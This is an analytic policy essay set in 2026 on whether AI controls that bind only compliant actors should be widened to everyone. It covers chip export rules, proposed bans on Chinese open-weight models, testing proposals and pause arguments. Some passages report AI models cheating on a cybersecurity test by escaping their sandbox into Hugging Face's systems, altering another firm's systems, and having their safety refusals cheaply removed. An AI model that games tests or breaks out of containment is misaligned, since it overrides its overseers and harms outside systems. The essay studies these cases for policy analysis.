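# Controls on AI that bind only compliant actors, and the argument for binding everyone

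## Which AI developers and users a partial control reaches

The United States limits exports of the chips that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, government agencies bar some suppliers' software from their computers, and AI companies promise to test their models before release. Nearly all such measures are partial controls, meaning that each restrains only some of those who could develop or use the technology. A compliant actor obeys a control without having to be physically stopped from breaking it. A holdout is a state, company or person that refuses the control or lies outside its reach. Some critics conclude that partial controls are useless because holdouts exist. Others want governments to adopt universal controls, which would restrain everyone able to build the most advanced AI, including the countries that impose the rules. Both positions depend on which actors partial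 controls reach, and that varies a good deal with the design of the control.

Much of the recent argument concerns open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, up to trillions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Most OpenAI and Anthropic models are closed, or hosted, meaning that the company keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, alter it and run it without telling the developer. In 2026 many of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies, including Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM).

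### The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that independent rankings put the model close to the best American systems, third on one general index and second on another. American companies were already turning to Chinese models because they cost less, and the launch revived an old dispute inside the Trump administration over whether to stop them.

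Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four attempts to counter Chinese AI the year before. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not send controlled goods or technology to without a licence. Two security offices considered an advisory discouraging companies from using Chinese models. The White House considered an order allowing US companies to host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Commerce also circulated draft rules based on its powers over domestic supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four, but some of those officials had since left. Even so, one of Axios' sources expected pressure on companies rather than a ban.

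Within days officials added a complaint about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. The administration accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would consider sanctions and Entity List designations, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations and threatened countermeasures, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance.

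The industry answered with open letters. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies warned on 22 July that a ban would raise American start-ups' costs while foreign competitors kept their access. Nvidia's broader letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later. Its 25 first signatories included Microsoft, Meta and IBM. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they are released and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they opposed prohibition, partly because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories to the letter by 2 August.

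OpenAI signed, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights as a category. Anthropic wanted to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Commercial interest explains some of these positions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia gains from every model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it holds. But OpenAI signed even though it sells access in the same way.

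No general ban followed. In early August the White House settled on a framework for government review of new models before release, which expressly exempts open models already released. On 19 October Representative John Moolenaar praised the Department of Homeland Security's ban on DeepSeek technology in all federal civilian agencies' IT systems, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A month later officials were discussing a much milder measure, requiring companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Reuters, in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), described the idea as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

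On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook* after a seven-month investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarised its case studies of three American companies. Airbnb runs versions of Qwen in an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a Moonshot model. DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families.

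The committees' 12 recommendations included an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where a model comes from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The committees also wanted to bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow waiver process, from federal systems and contract work. A company with no federal contract and no part in critical infrastructure could keep using Qwen.

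### Whom a ban on use would bind

Two broad dangers motivate most proposals to control advanced AI. One is misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm, such as breaking into a bank's network. The other is loss of control, in which the system itself acts in a way that its developers did not intend and cannot easily stop.

Each danger had an example in 2026. Over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The other case came in July, when the American laboratory OpenAI was testing models with their safeguards switched off. To cheat on a cybersecurity test, the models broke out of their isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, an American company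 that hosts open models.

Banning American companies from using Chinese models would have prevented neither event. The bank attacker was already committing a crime and could download the same files as anyone else. Refusals built into a model do little to stop such a person. The House report estimates the cost of cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent at $4,400.

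The ban would, however, have bound Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in. Its staff tried to analyse the intrusion with hosted frontier models, but safety guardrails blocked the work because the providers could not tell a defender's request from an attacker's. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Uren, this took hours instead of the usual days. A comparable American open-weight model would have done as well, so the harm from a ban depends partly on whether such a model exists. By calling for an American initiative, the committees conceded that the alternatives were weak.

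Stopping attackers was only one purpose of the proposals. The committees also feared that American firms would come to depend on Chinese models. A firm that builds its services on these models may inherit hidden flaws, and may find the models costly to replace if Beijing or the developer changes the terms. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, likewise separates the Chinese state's own use of AI from the spread of Chinese systems through open release and aggressive pricing. For the second problem, compliant companies are the right ones to bind, because the rule is meant to prevent their dependence. The objection that a ban restrains only the law-abiding is therefore strong when the ban is meant to stop hackers, but much weaker when it is meant to prevent dependence.

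### Chip export rules

The actors a control legally applies to can differ widely from those whose behaviour it actually changes, whether or not they are willing to comply. Chip export rules are one example.

A chip rule places legal duties on sellers, both the companies that design and ship advanced chips and the makers of the machines that produce them. The American Action Forum notes that since 2022 the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict China's access to those machines, and that controls have more recently extended to remote cloud computing, which lets customers use chips without possessing them. The rule targets Chinese AI developers and the Chinese military, but they are not obliged to obey Washington and the rule places no duty on them.

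Controls on advanced chips work because the chips are scarce and have so few suppliers that a government can restrain the buyers by regulating the sellers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours the controls, claims only that they "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and field frontier AI (FDD 2025), which is a more modest and more defensible aim than prevention.

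A chip rule misses developers who already have enough chips, buy from smugglers or manage with Chinese ones. Zhipu is on the Entity List, yet it released what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The rule also does little about people who only want to run a finished model, because that takes far less computing than training one. An attacker who downloads Zhipu's GLM model benefits from whatever chips Zhipu managed to obtain.

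### Export rules on hosted models: the directive of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

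The directive treated use of the model as an export, even though the weights never left Anthropic's servers. American export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export, and the directive applied the same idea to the use of a model. It therefore covered a French engineer in Boston as well as a customer in Paris. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship of every user, including every corporate customer's employees, and a payment card or an email address does not establish that. The only sure way to exclude foreign nationals was to block all users. Access returned on 1 July, according to the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

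The rule legally covered only foreign persons, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans, so every American customer lost access too. It constrained foreigners less than it appeared to, because they could use another company's hosted model or download an open one. If Anthropic had been able to apply the rule as written, American criminals would have kept their access.

Better identity checks would have narrowed the shutdown, but they would have raised costs and reduced privacy for every customer. They would also have worked best on people who tell the truth. According to the House report, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Someone who gets access this way for a few weeks can train another model on the outputs they collect, and cutting off the account afterwards does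 not undo the training. The administration accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, one of the two models in the June directive.

Just Security points out that extending this kind of rule to open-weight models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded the weights, which would destroy open access, and that the rule would still do little about domestic misuse.

### Vendor bans and procurement bans

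A vendor ban forbids people to buy or use the products of named suppliers. The term also covers a supplier's refusal to serve named customers. A procurement ban is a vendor ban that a government imposes on its own agencies and contractors.

The October order against DeepSeek is a procurement ban that binds federal civilian agencies. The government can inspect their computers, so compliance should be high. The order aims to protect federal systems from a supplier that officials distrust and to deny that supplier a customer. It does not cover private companies, state governments or any developer it does not name. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all make models that a federal office might use instead. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act, still a bill in October, would cover those models too by banning all AI models from foreign adversaries in federal IT systems.

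Naming suppliers is also a political choice, and the suppliers listed may not be the riskiest ones. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) observed in March that the U.S. government had not designated DeepSeek a supply chain risk, while it was in open conflict with an American developer.

A company can also break a vendor ban without knowing it, because someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The public learned that Cursor's main model was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified it. A Cursor customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models would have had no way to do so before then. Without the provenance records and bills of materials that the House committees propose, even a willing company cannot be sure it is complying. Replacing a model can also take time. DoorDash told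 the committees that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately, but that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

The legal boundary is as unclear as the technical one. JP Schnapper-Casteras, arguing against a ban on Chinese models for the Atlantic Council, asks how it would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative later hosted in Europe. He has an interest in the answer because he is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but a statute would still have to settle each case. A strict definition of a Chinese model would cover many American products only distantly derived from one, while a loose definition would let a company escape the ban by retraining a model slightly.

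### Voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment binds the company that makes it, for as long as the company chooses to keep it. Examples include promises to test models before release and pledges to pause development under certain conditions. The White House framework of August 2026 is also voluntary, and lets companies submit closed models for government review on agreed security terms.

Trump's AI framework imposes no legal duty. Companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces," according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), who added, "China doesn't care about that." The framework is meant to address dangerous capabilities in new models, whoever builds them, but its review covers only models that developers volunteer. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese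 models Kimi K3 and Qwen.

A control that covers few companies can still have a substantial effect. If the companies that volunteer also have the most capable models, their commitments may catch a new danger where it first appears. This advantage lasts only while those companies stay ahead and keep their promises, and many of their employees doubt that promises will hold under competition. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which Willison describes. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Amodei was among the signatories.

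### Whose compliance a rule needs

A chip rule depends on the seller's compliance, so it can reach even a hostile buyer. Each new chip has to come from one of a few manufacturers, which have factories, shareholders and licences to lose. For each shipment, a buyer trying to get around the rule has to find a seller or middleman willing to break the law. Controls on access to a hosted model likewise depend on the provider's compliance. The June directive took effect at once because Anthropic could switch the models off without its customers' agreement.

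A ban on using downloadable models depends on users complying. Once the weights are public, anyone with a copy can make another, so there is no seller to regulate, and the developer cannot revoke or update the copies. An enforcer has to find the users. That is easy with companies like Airbnb and DoorDash, which answer letters from Congress, but hard with a criminal who keeps a copy on a private server and will not cooperate. For this reason, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* judges that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible to enforce.

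The contrast is a matter of degree, because large models need large computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to four bits each, they fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people who want to use a model that size will rent it from a hosting service. The order that the White House considered in 2025 would have placed the duty on those hosts, in effect treating them as sellers. It would have reached customers of American hosts, but not anyone who rents abroad, owns the hardware or settles for a smaller model.

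A seller-side rule could also apply earlier, before a developer publishes the weights. For a Chinese model, the decision to publish belongs to a Chinese company and ultimately to the Chinese government. That government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models for its own reasons. Uren suspects the government will not be comfortable for long with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. The US government can restrict the chips used to build such a model and the American services that host it, but it has no direct say over the release.

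## The argument for binding everyone, from its weakest to its strongest form

Opponents of a ban on Chinese AI models often object that it would stop only people who follow the law. The AI reporter Tony Peng wrote that a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while bad actors abroad would download the files anyway. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes this objection to answer it.

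People draw three conclusions from the objection. Some would drop the control because it burdens honest users and leaves dangerous ones alone. Some would keep it as partly useful, because delaying dangerous users or raising their costs can be worthwhile. Others would extend it to everyone.

The objection alone does not settle whether to drop the control, keep it or extend it. Dropping it makes sense if it does little good even among the people it reaches, and keeping it makes sense if the benefit of the delay outweighs the drawbacks. Extending it makes sense only if a wider control would restrain people who escape the narrower one.

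The middle position is common among specialists, including some who oppose particular controls. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the June shutdown of two Anthropic models as reckless, but conceded that an export control "can buy friction and time". CNAS researchers writing in Just Security expected a rushed ban on Chinese models to fail because nobody can recall weights that users have already downloaded. They still favoured testing the models and restricting some uses.

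### The outlaw slogans

American opponents of gun control have long expressed the first conclusion in a slogan. Popik explains in *When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns* that it means honest people would give up their guns and criminals would keep theirs. O'Toole (2013), in *Slogan*, traced it to a December 1967 newspaper column about bumper stickers.

Philip Zimmermann adapted the slogan to encryption. In 1991 he released PGP, a free program that scrambles email so that only the intended recipient can read it. He was reacting to a Senate bill that urged makers of communications equipment to give the government a way to read customers' messages when the law authorised it. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, he wrote, "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." He was predicting that a ban would fail and also that it would harm the people who obeyed it. Businesses and private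 citizens need encryption against criminals, competitors and foreign governments, so those who obeyed would lose protection against those who did not. A ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face in the same position after the July break-in.

The slogan's logic, though, applies to every law, including the useful ones, because anyone who breaks a law is an outlaw by definition. The linguist Laurence Horn (2013), in *Slogan*, recalled the kind of parody that shows this: when car theft is outlawed, only outlaws will steal cars. Guns, encryption and AI models differ from car theft because law-abiding people have good uses for them. The slogan is a strong argument against a ban when the ban would burden those people heavily and barely reduce outlaws' access, and both points need evidence.

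MacCarthy replies that gun bans have greatly improved public safety in many countries, and that governments forbid copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images even though some people break those laws. He expects that outlawing a dangerous model would drive it underground and that ordinary companies would avoid it. This is a good reply when the harm rises with the number of offenders, because a law can then do a lot of good without stopping everyone, but it is weaker when a single offender could cause a catastrophe. People who fear that kind of danger are the most likely to want a control on everyone.

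Governments hear a similar objection about competition between countries, that the United States will fall behind China if it regulates AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, answered that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years under the world's most burdensome AI regulations. This is good evidence that rules such as those on labelling AI-generated content need not cripple an industry. But China has not imposed a rule that would stop companies from training more capable models, so its record is poor evidence about the effects of such a rule.

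Zimmermann's essay also gives an early example of the third conclusion, as a warning. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones and other equipment. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that it could listen in when the law allowed. Manufacturers could choose whether to use the chip, so a criminal could buy a phone with different encryption. Zimmermann concluded that the government would next have to outlaw other cryptography to make Clipper fully effective. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, said in 1994 that he would have to seek legislation if the public rejected Clipper and if other encryption blocked wiretaps. Both men thought the voluntary scheme might lead to legislation, and Zimmermann saw that as a reason to resist it from the start.

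### Hobbes and Hardin on restraint by some

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the case for binding everyone its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 14, he imagines people with no government, each free to do anything they think necessary to survive. They would all be safer if everyone gave up part of that freedom. But anyone who gave it up when the others did not would "expose himself to prey", and Hobbes thinks nobody has a duty to do that.

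Promises do not solve the problem, because whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the others will follow. Hobbes's solution is a common power strong enough to compel everyone. Once it exists, the fear of going first is no longer reasonable, and the person who agreed to go first must do so.

In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes adds that people have duties even before such a power exists. They must sincerely want general restraint and work towards it, although they need not practise it alone. Someone who is sufficiently assured that others will comply, but still refuses to do so, is choosing war.

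Most people who want to pause AI development make a similar distinction between a unilateral pause, in which one company or country halts whether or not others do, and a conditional pause, which begins or continues only if specified others halt too. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander mocks opponents who answer every proposal for a conditional pause as if it were unilateral. He quotes the activist group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China also signs, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who does not want any country to stop alone and fall behind. David Krueger, a speaker at recent pause protests, proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a plan in which leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop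 together, with verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would lose ground to its competitors without achieving its safety aims.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, added a different reason for binding everyone. He imagined herdsmen who share a pasture. Each gets the whole benefit of any animal he adds, but they all share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin argued that appealing to conscience makes matters worse, because conscientious herdsmen hold back and the others take what is left. His remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". He gave the examples of bank robbery, which society prohibits instead of relying on robbers' consciences, and taxes, which are compulsory because voluntary ones would favour people without scruples. Hardin was writing about population growth, and he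 used the argument to reject the freedom to have as many children as one wants, which shows how much coercion it can seem to justify.

Hobbes worried about what happens to the person who complies. In AI, that would be a company that pauses and loses its customers, or a country that pauses and becomes weaker than its rivals. Hardin worried about what happens to everyone else when scrupulous people withdraw, which in AI would leave careless developers to build the most powerful systems.

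Both writers relied on an authority that could coerce people who refused. Most countries have such an authority within their borders, but there is no government above the United States or China. Hobbes's reasoning can therefore support dropping a control as easily as extending it. If others will not give up a freedom and nobody can make them, he sees no reason for anyone to give it up. The case for extending a control depends on whether someone could enforce the wider rule.

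### Why a wider rule may restrain nobody new

The simplest argument for a universal control is that holdouts escape a partial one, so the rule should apply to everyone. This ignores enforcement and confuses the actors a rule legally covers with the actors whose behaviour it changes. If every country had made it a crime to run the DeepSeek model used against South Korea's banks, the attacker, who was already breaking the law, would still have had the files.

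Covering more actors helps when some of those not yet covered would obey the rule. Most private hospitals, for example, would comply with a ban on DeepSeek that covered them. Alibaba has strong reasons to follow a Chinese statute restricting what it may train, but no duty to follow an American one.

Someone willing to break the law can ignore a broad rule as easily as a narrow one, so a wider control has to do more than apply to more people. It might place duties on the few manufacturers of advanced chips or on the companies that rent out computing power. It might also involve the government of the country where that person works, which can inspect buildings and arrest people.

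### MacCarthy's case for testing every capable model

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) made a moderate proposal on 3 August, during the dispute over Kimi K3. It argued that the United States should test every sufficiently capable model, wherever it comes from, for safety before allowing it on the American market. MacCarthy called limits aimed only at China a "smokescreen for protectionism" and suggested that an international body do the testing.

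Ten days later MacCarthy criticised the White House's new review framework for leaving out open-weight models. His best example was a closed model from an American company, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. During a cybersecurity test, an outside testing firm's mistake let the model onto the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy argued that it would make no sense to exempt that version from testing just because anyone could download it. Cybersecurity researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

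The usual objection is that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or further training, and that this is no reason to leave them out. His reply does not fully meet the objection, because testing a model as released does not measure what it can do after someone has altered it. Testers would need to remove the safeguards themselves and test the result, and some open models that pass the ordinary test would probably fail that one.

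MacCarthy accepts that tests need a penalty, so he would ban models that fail them. He argues that the ban would reach more people than critics suppose, because users have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The ban would still miss anyone who already has a copy and suitable hardware. He considers users and companies outside American jurisdiction the harder problem. He wants the United States to cooperate with China on narrow technical dangers, and he thinks American negotiators would be in a stronger position if every developer had to pass the same tests to sell to Americans.

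Even-handed rules of this kind appeal to people who disagree about much else. The Atlantic Council published its case against banning Chinese models under the heading "Regulate conduct, not code". Anthropic's call for mandatory testing is also even-handed, since the tests would cover its own models.

MacCarthy's proposal would bind American developers as well as Chinese ones, but it would not limit what any of them may develop. A company could train a model of any size, fail the test, and still keep the model for its own use or sell it abroad. Because the test is a condition on entering the market, the proposal would do little about dangers that arise before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

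A person can therefore agree with everything MacCarthy proposes and still oppose any pause. The proposal gives them a reason to favor limiting development only if they also believe that no available test could show a sufficiently powerful system to be safe, and that building such a system is dangerous even if nobody sells it.

### The argument in five premises

People who do want to limit all developers rarely write out every step of their reasoning. Reconstructed in its strongest form from their texts, the argument has five premises:

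1. The danger comes from what an AI system can do, whoever builds it.
2. Developers outside a partial control soon reach the same capability.
3. Restraining some developers shifts development to less careful ones.
4. A wider control can restrain even developers who are unwilling to comply.
5. The wider control costs less than the harm it averts.

The conclusion is that anyone who supports a partial control because of a catastrophic danger has stronger reason to support a control on all developers, including themselves. This conclusion does not apply to people who support one for another reason, such as keeping American companies from depending on Chinese suppliers.

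Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), he argues that a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would have to cover the whole world because such a system would threaten everyone wherever it was built. He adds that a nation gains nothing by building a system that would kill its own people too, while nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals.

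Scher also thinks a treaty could restrain unwilling actors. He estimates that about three factories make the main processing component of all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from there. He adds that governments could act against countries that refused to join. He admits that small data centres would be hard to find and that a ban on AI research looks difficult to verify.

The online essay *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* is the closest published statement of the whole argument. It argues that aligning one powerful AI system, or making it pursue the goals its developers intend, would not stop someone else from building an unsafe one. Society would still need regulation that could keep advanced AI away from all but a few trusted developers. The essay adds that regulation strong enough to deny access to "almost everyone" could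 also deny it to the leading laboratories, which "equals an AI Pause".

The last step is technically plausible. The leading laboratories have huge data centres in known locations, so an inspectorate able to find a secret project could certainly find them. Politically the step is much harder, because the countries with the leading laboratories are also the ones whose help an inspectorate would need most. Those countries may agree to police others only if they can keep their own projects. Scher himself describes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain of this type, in which the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons and the other members got access to civilian nuclear power. The treaty has lasted for decades and those powers still have their weapons, so a control that exempts the leading countries may not later extend to them.

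A reader of the essay objected that a single aligned system could make the world safer by helping to detect and stop dangerous ones. The author agreed that this might reduce the risk somewhat, but replied that only a state could lawfully use such a system to prevent others from building AI, and that the state would need regulation first. The reply supports the need for regulation, but it also gives a state that intends to enforce the rules a reason to want its own advanced system.

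Other writers support individual premises without accepting the conclusion. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* describes Chinese AI as nearly as worrying as American AI, partly because the American lead is a year at most. It adds that Chinese AI would be somewhat less worrying if Chinese companies took the precautions that American ones do, which supports the claim that some developers are less careful than others. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyberattack skills. He concludes that the United States should build safer open models of its own.

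Sebastian Mallaby made a partial case for a wider control in the New York Times in April 2026. According to the summary in Financial Radars' *Op-Ed* (2026), he reported that Chinese firms were getting around the chip rules by renting data-centre capacity abroad, and concluded that Washington should work with Beijing on safety. Such cooperation could include a limit on all developers, or it could involve only sharing test results.

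### Which premises the conclusion needs

The conclusion compares two controls, so it depends on what the wider one would add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent without any control, 8 percent with a partial control and 3 percent with a universal one. A supporter of the partial control should then ask whether lowering the risk by another five percentage points is worth the additional cost. If p is the chance of catastrophe under the partial control, u the chance under the universal control, H the harm a catastrophe would do and K the additional cost, the universal control is better when

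(p − u) × H > K.

The value of u has to allow for the possibility that the universal control breaks down or that some developers evade it.

Four of the premises are indispensable. If outsiders could not catch up, a control on the leading developers would already make p small, and extending it would achieve little. If nobody could enforce the wider control against the unwilling, u would be about as high as p, and the argument would reduce to the simple version that leaves out enforcement. If the danger came only from certain builders, binding the others would add to the control's drawbacks without reducing the risk. And even a control that worked perfectly would be a mistake if its drawbacks outweighed the harm it prevented. Those drawbacks include delays to AI's medical and economic benefits, and perhaps intrusive surveillance, which may be necessary to survive some technologies under the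 philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

The argument holds even if restraint does not shift development to less careful companies. If the outsiders were as careful as the developers who stopped, they would still reach the dangerous capability, and the partial control would only have delayed it. If they are less careful, p rises further and may exceed the 10 percent risk of having no control. That strengthens the case for a universal control, but also the case for dropping the partial one. Someone who believes that a unilateral pause shifts development to less careful companies, and that nobody can restrain those companies, should oppose the pause.

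The catch-up premise needs more evidence for some controls than for others. A voluntary pause by American companies does not bind Chinese developers, so its value depends on how quickly they could close the gap. An American chip rule leaves out American developers, who are already ahead and will probably reach the capability first. If that capability is dangerous whoever builds it, the rule fails to prevent the danger even if China never catches up.

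### The charge of inconsistency

Critics use much of the same material to accuse particular people of contradicting themselves by calling advanced AI a catastrophic danger while seeking to restrict only their rivals. Hobbes stated the underlying principle in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, where he wrote that when people make peace, nobody should keep a right that they would not allow everyone else. He called those who break this rule "arrogant".

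Anthropic is the usual target. Its July statement asked for tighter chip controls on authoritarian governments but no limit on its own training. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya observes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that the company objects to capability in "the wrong state's hands", not in the hands of states generally. The firm writes that this may be sound American policy, but "it is not a safety argument".

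A different criticism concerns self-interest. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models cut into their business. A commentary from Fudan University likewise contrasts American AI companies' safety claims with their commercial and political interests. Such interests are a good reason to have someone else check the companies' claims, and Hobbes would not have let anyone judge their own case. But a company that profits from a rule can still be consistent and right that the rule is needed.

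The charge of inconsistency holds only against someone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion. Many supporters of partial controls reject a premise. Some think a worldwide limit would be unenforceable, or that its downsides would be too great. Others would prefer a worldwide limit but support chip controls in the meantime because governments can adopt them now. Amodei may belong to this group, since he supports chip controls and signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

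Showing that someone is inconsistent in supporting chip controls but opposing limits at home would not show that everyone should be bound. That person could resolve the contradiction by dropping their support for chip controls instead of accepting the limits. Showing that they had been consistent would not help the opponents of a universal control either, because they may have been wrong about the danger all along.

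Anthropic's main defence is that the danger depends on who builds the system. It argues that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments, above all the Chinese Communist Party, could use it to entrench their power. Restricting only some governments makes sense against that danger. But Anthropic also fears that AI systems might escape their developers' control, and a chip rule aimed at China would not prevent that in an American laboratory. For this second danger, Anthropic relies on safety tests that would apply to its own models too. Its position is consistent if it believes such tests are enough to catch a dangerous system in time. Wanting only China to stop is much harder to defend for someone who thinks the tests are inadequate.

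## Whether the danger depends on who builds the system

The argument for binding everyone rests on the premise that the danger comes from what an AI system can do, whoever builds it. This is nearly true of some dangers and plainly false of others. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written about several of these dangers, and his view of whom to restrain depends on which one he is discussing.

### Amodei's account of the dangers

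In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. They are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and act ten times as fast as everyone else. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

Amodei worries that AI systems might have aims of their own and take over. Or they might follow anyone's instructions, and so help a terrorist kill far more people than the terrorist could alone. Or a single government or company might control them all and use them to dominate everyone else. He also worries about mass unemployment and the side effects of very fast scientific progress.

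He explains in a footnote why he fears different actors in different cases. To seize power, an actor must be strong enough to overcome everyone else, so he worries about the few who are already powerful or close to the technology. Destruction takes much less strength wherever attack is easier than defence, so there he worries about large numbers of small actors. His main example is biological weapons. The few people who can make one now tend to have good careers and no wish to kill millions, but he expects AI to give the ability to people who do have that wish.

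Amodei ranks the actors who might seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines strong AI with autocratic government and a surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could more easily turn them on its own citizens. Undemocratic countries with large data centres are third. AI companies are fourth, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one.

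In his July post on open-weight models, which Anthropic published, Amodei's primary concern was that authoritarian governments would build models more powerful than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. Misuse by attackers and serious alignment problems in the models themselves came second. This ranking helps explain why he thought banning American companies from using Chinese models was beside the point, since the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that only the army and the security ministry ever saw.

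### Loss of control and the builder's care

Once a system has escaped its makers' control, their nationality and intentions stop mattering, because the system no longer does what they want. An escaped American system is as dangerous as an equally capable Chinese one. Who builds the system matters before then, because some makers train and test more carefully and are more willing to stop when something looks wrong.

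How much it matters who builds the system therefore depends on how much a careful builder can reduce the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that care would barely reduce it today, because nobody is close to making a superintelligent system follow its operators' intent. It calls competition between countries to build one "a race to suicide".

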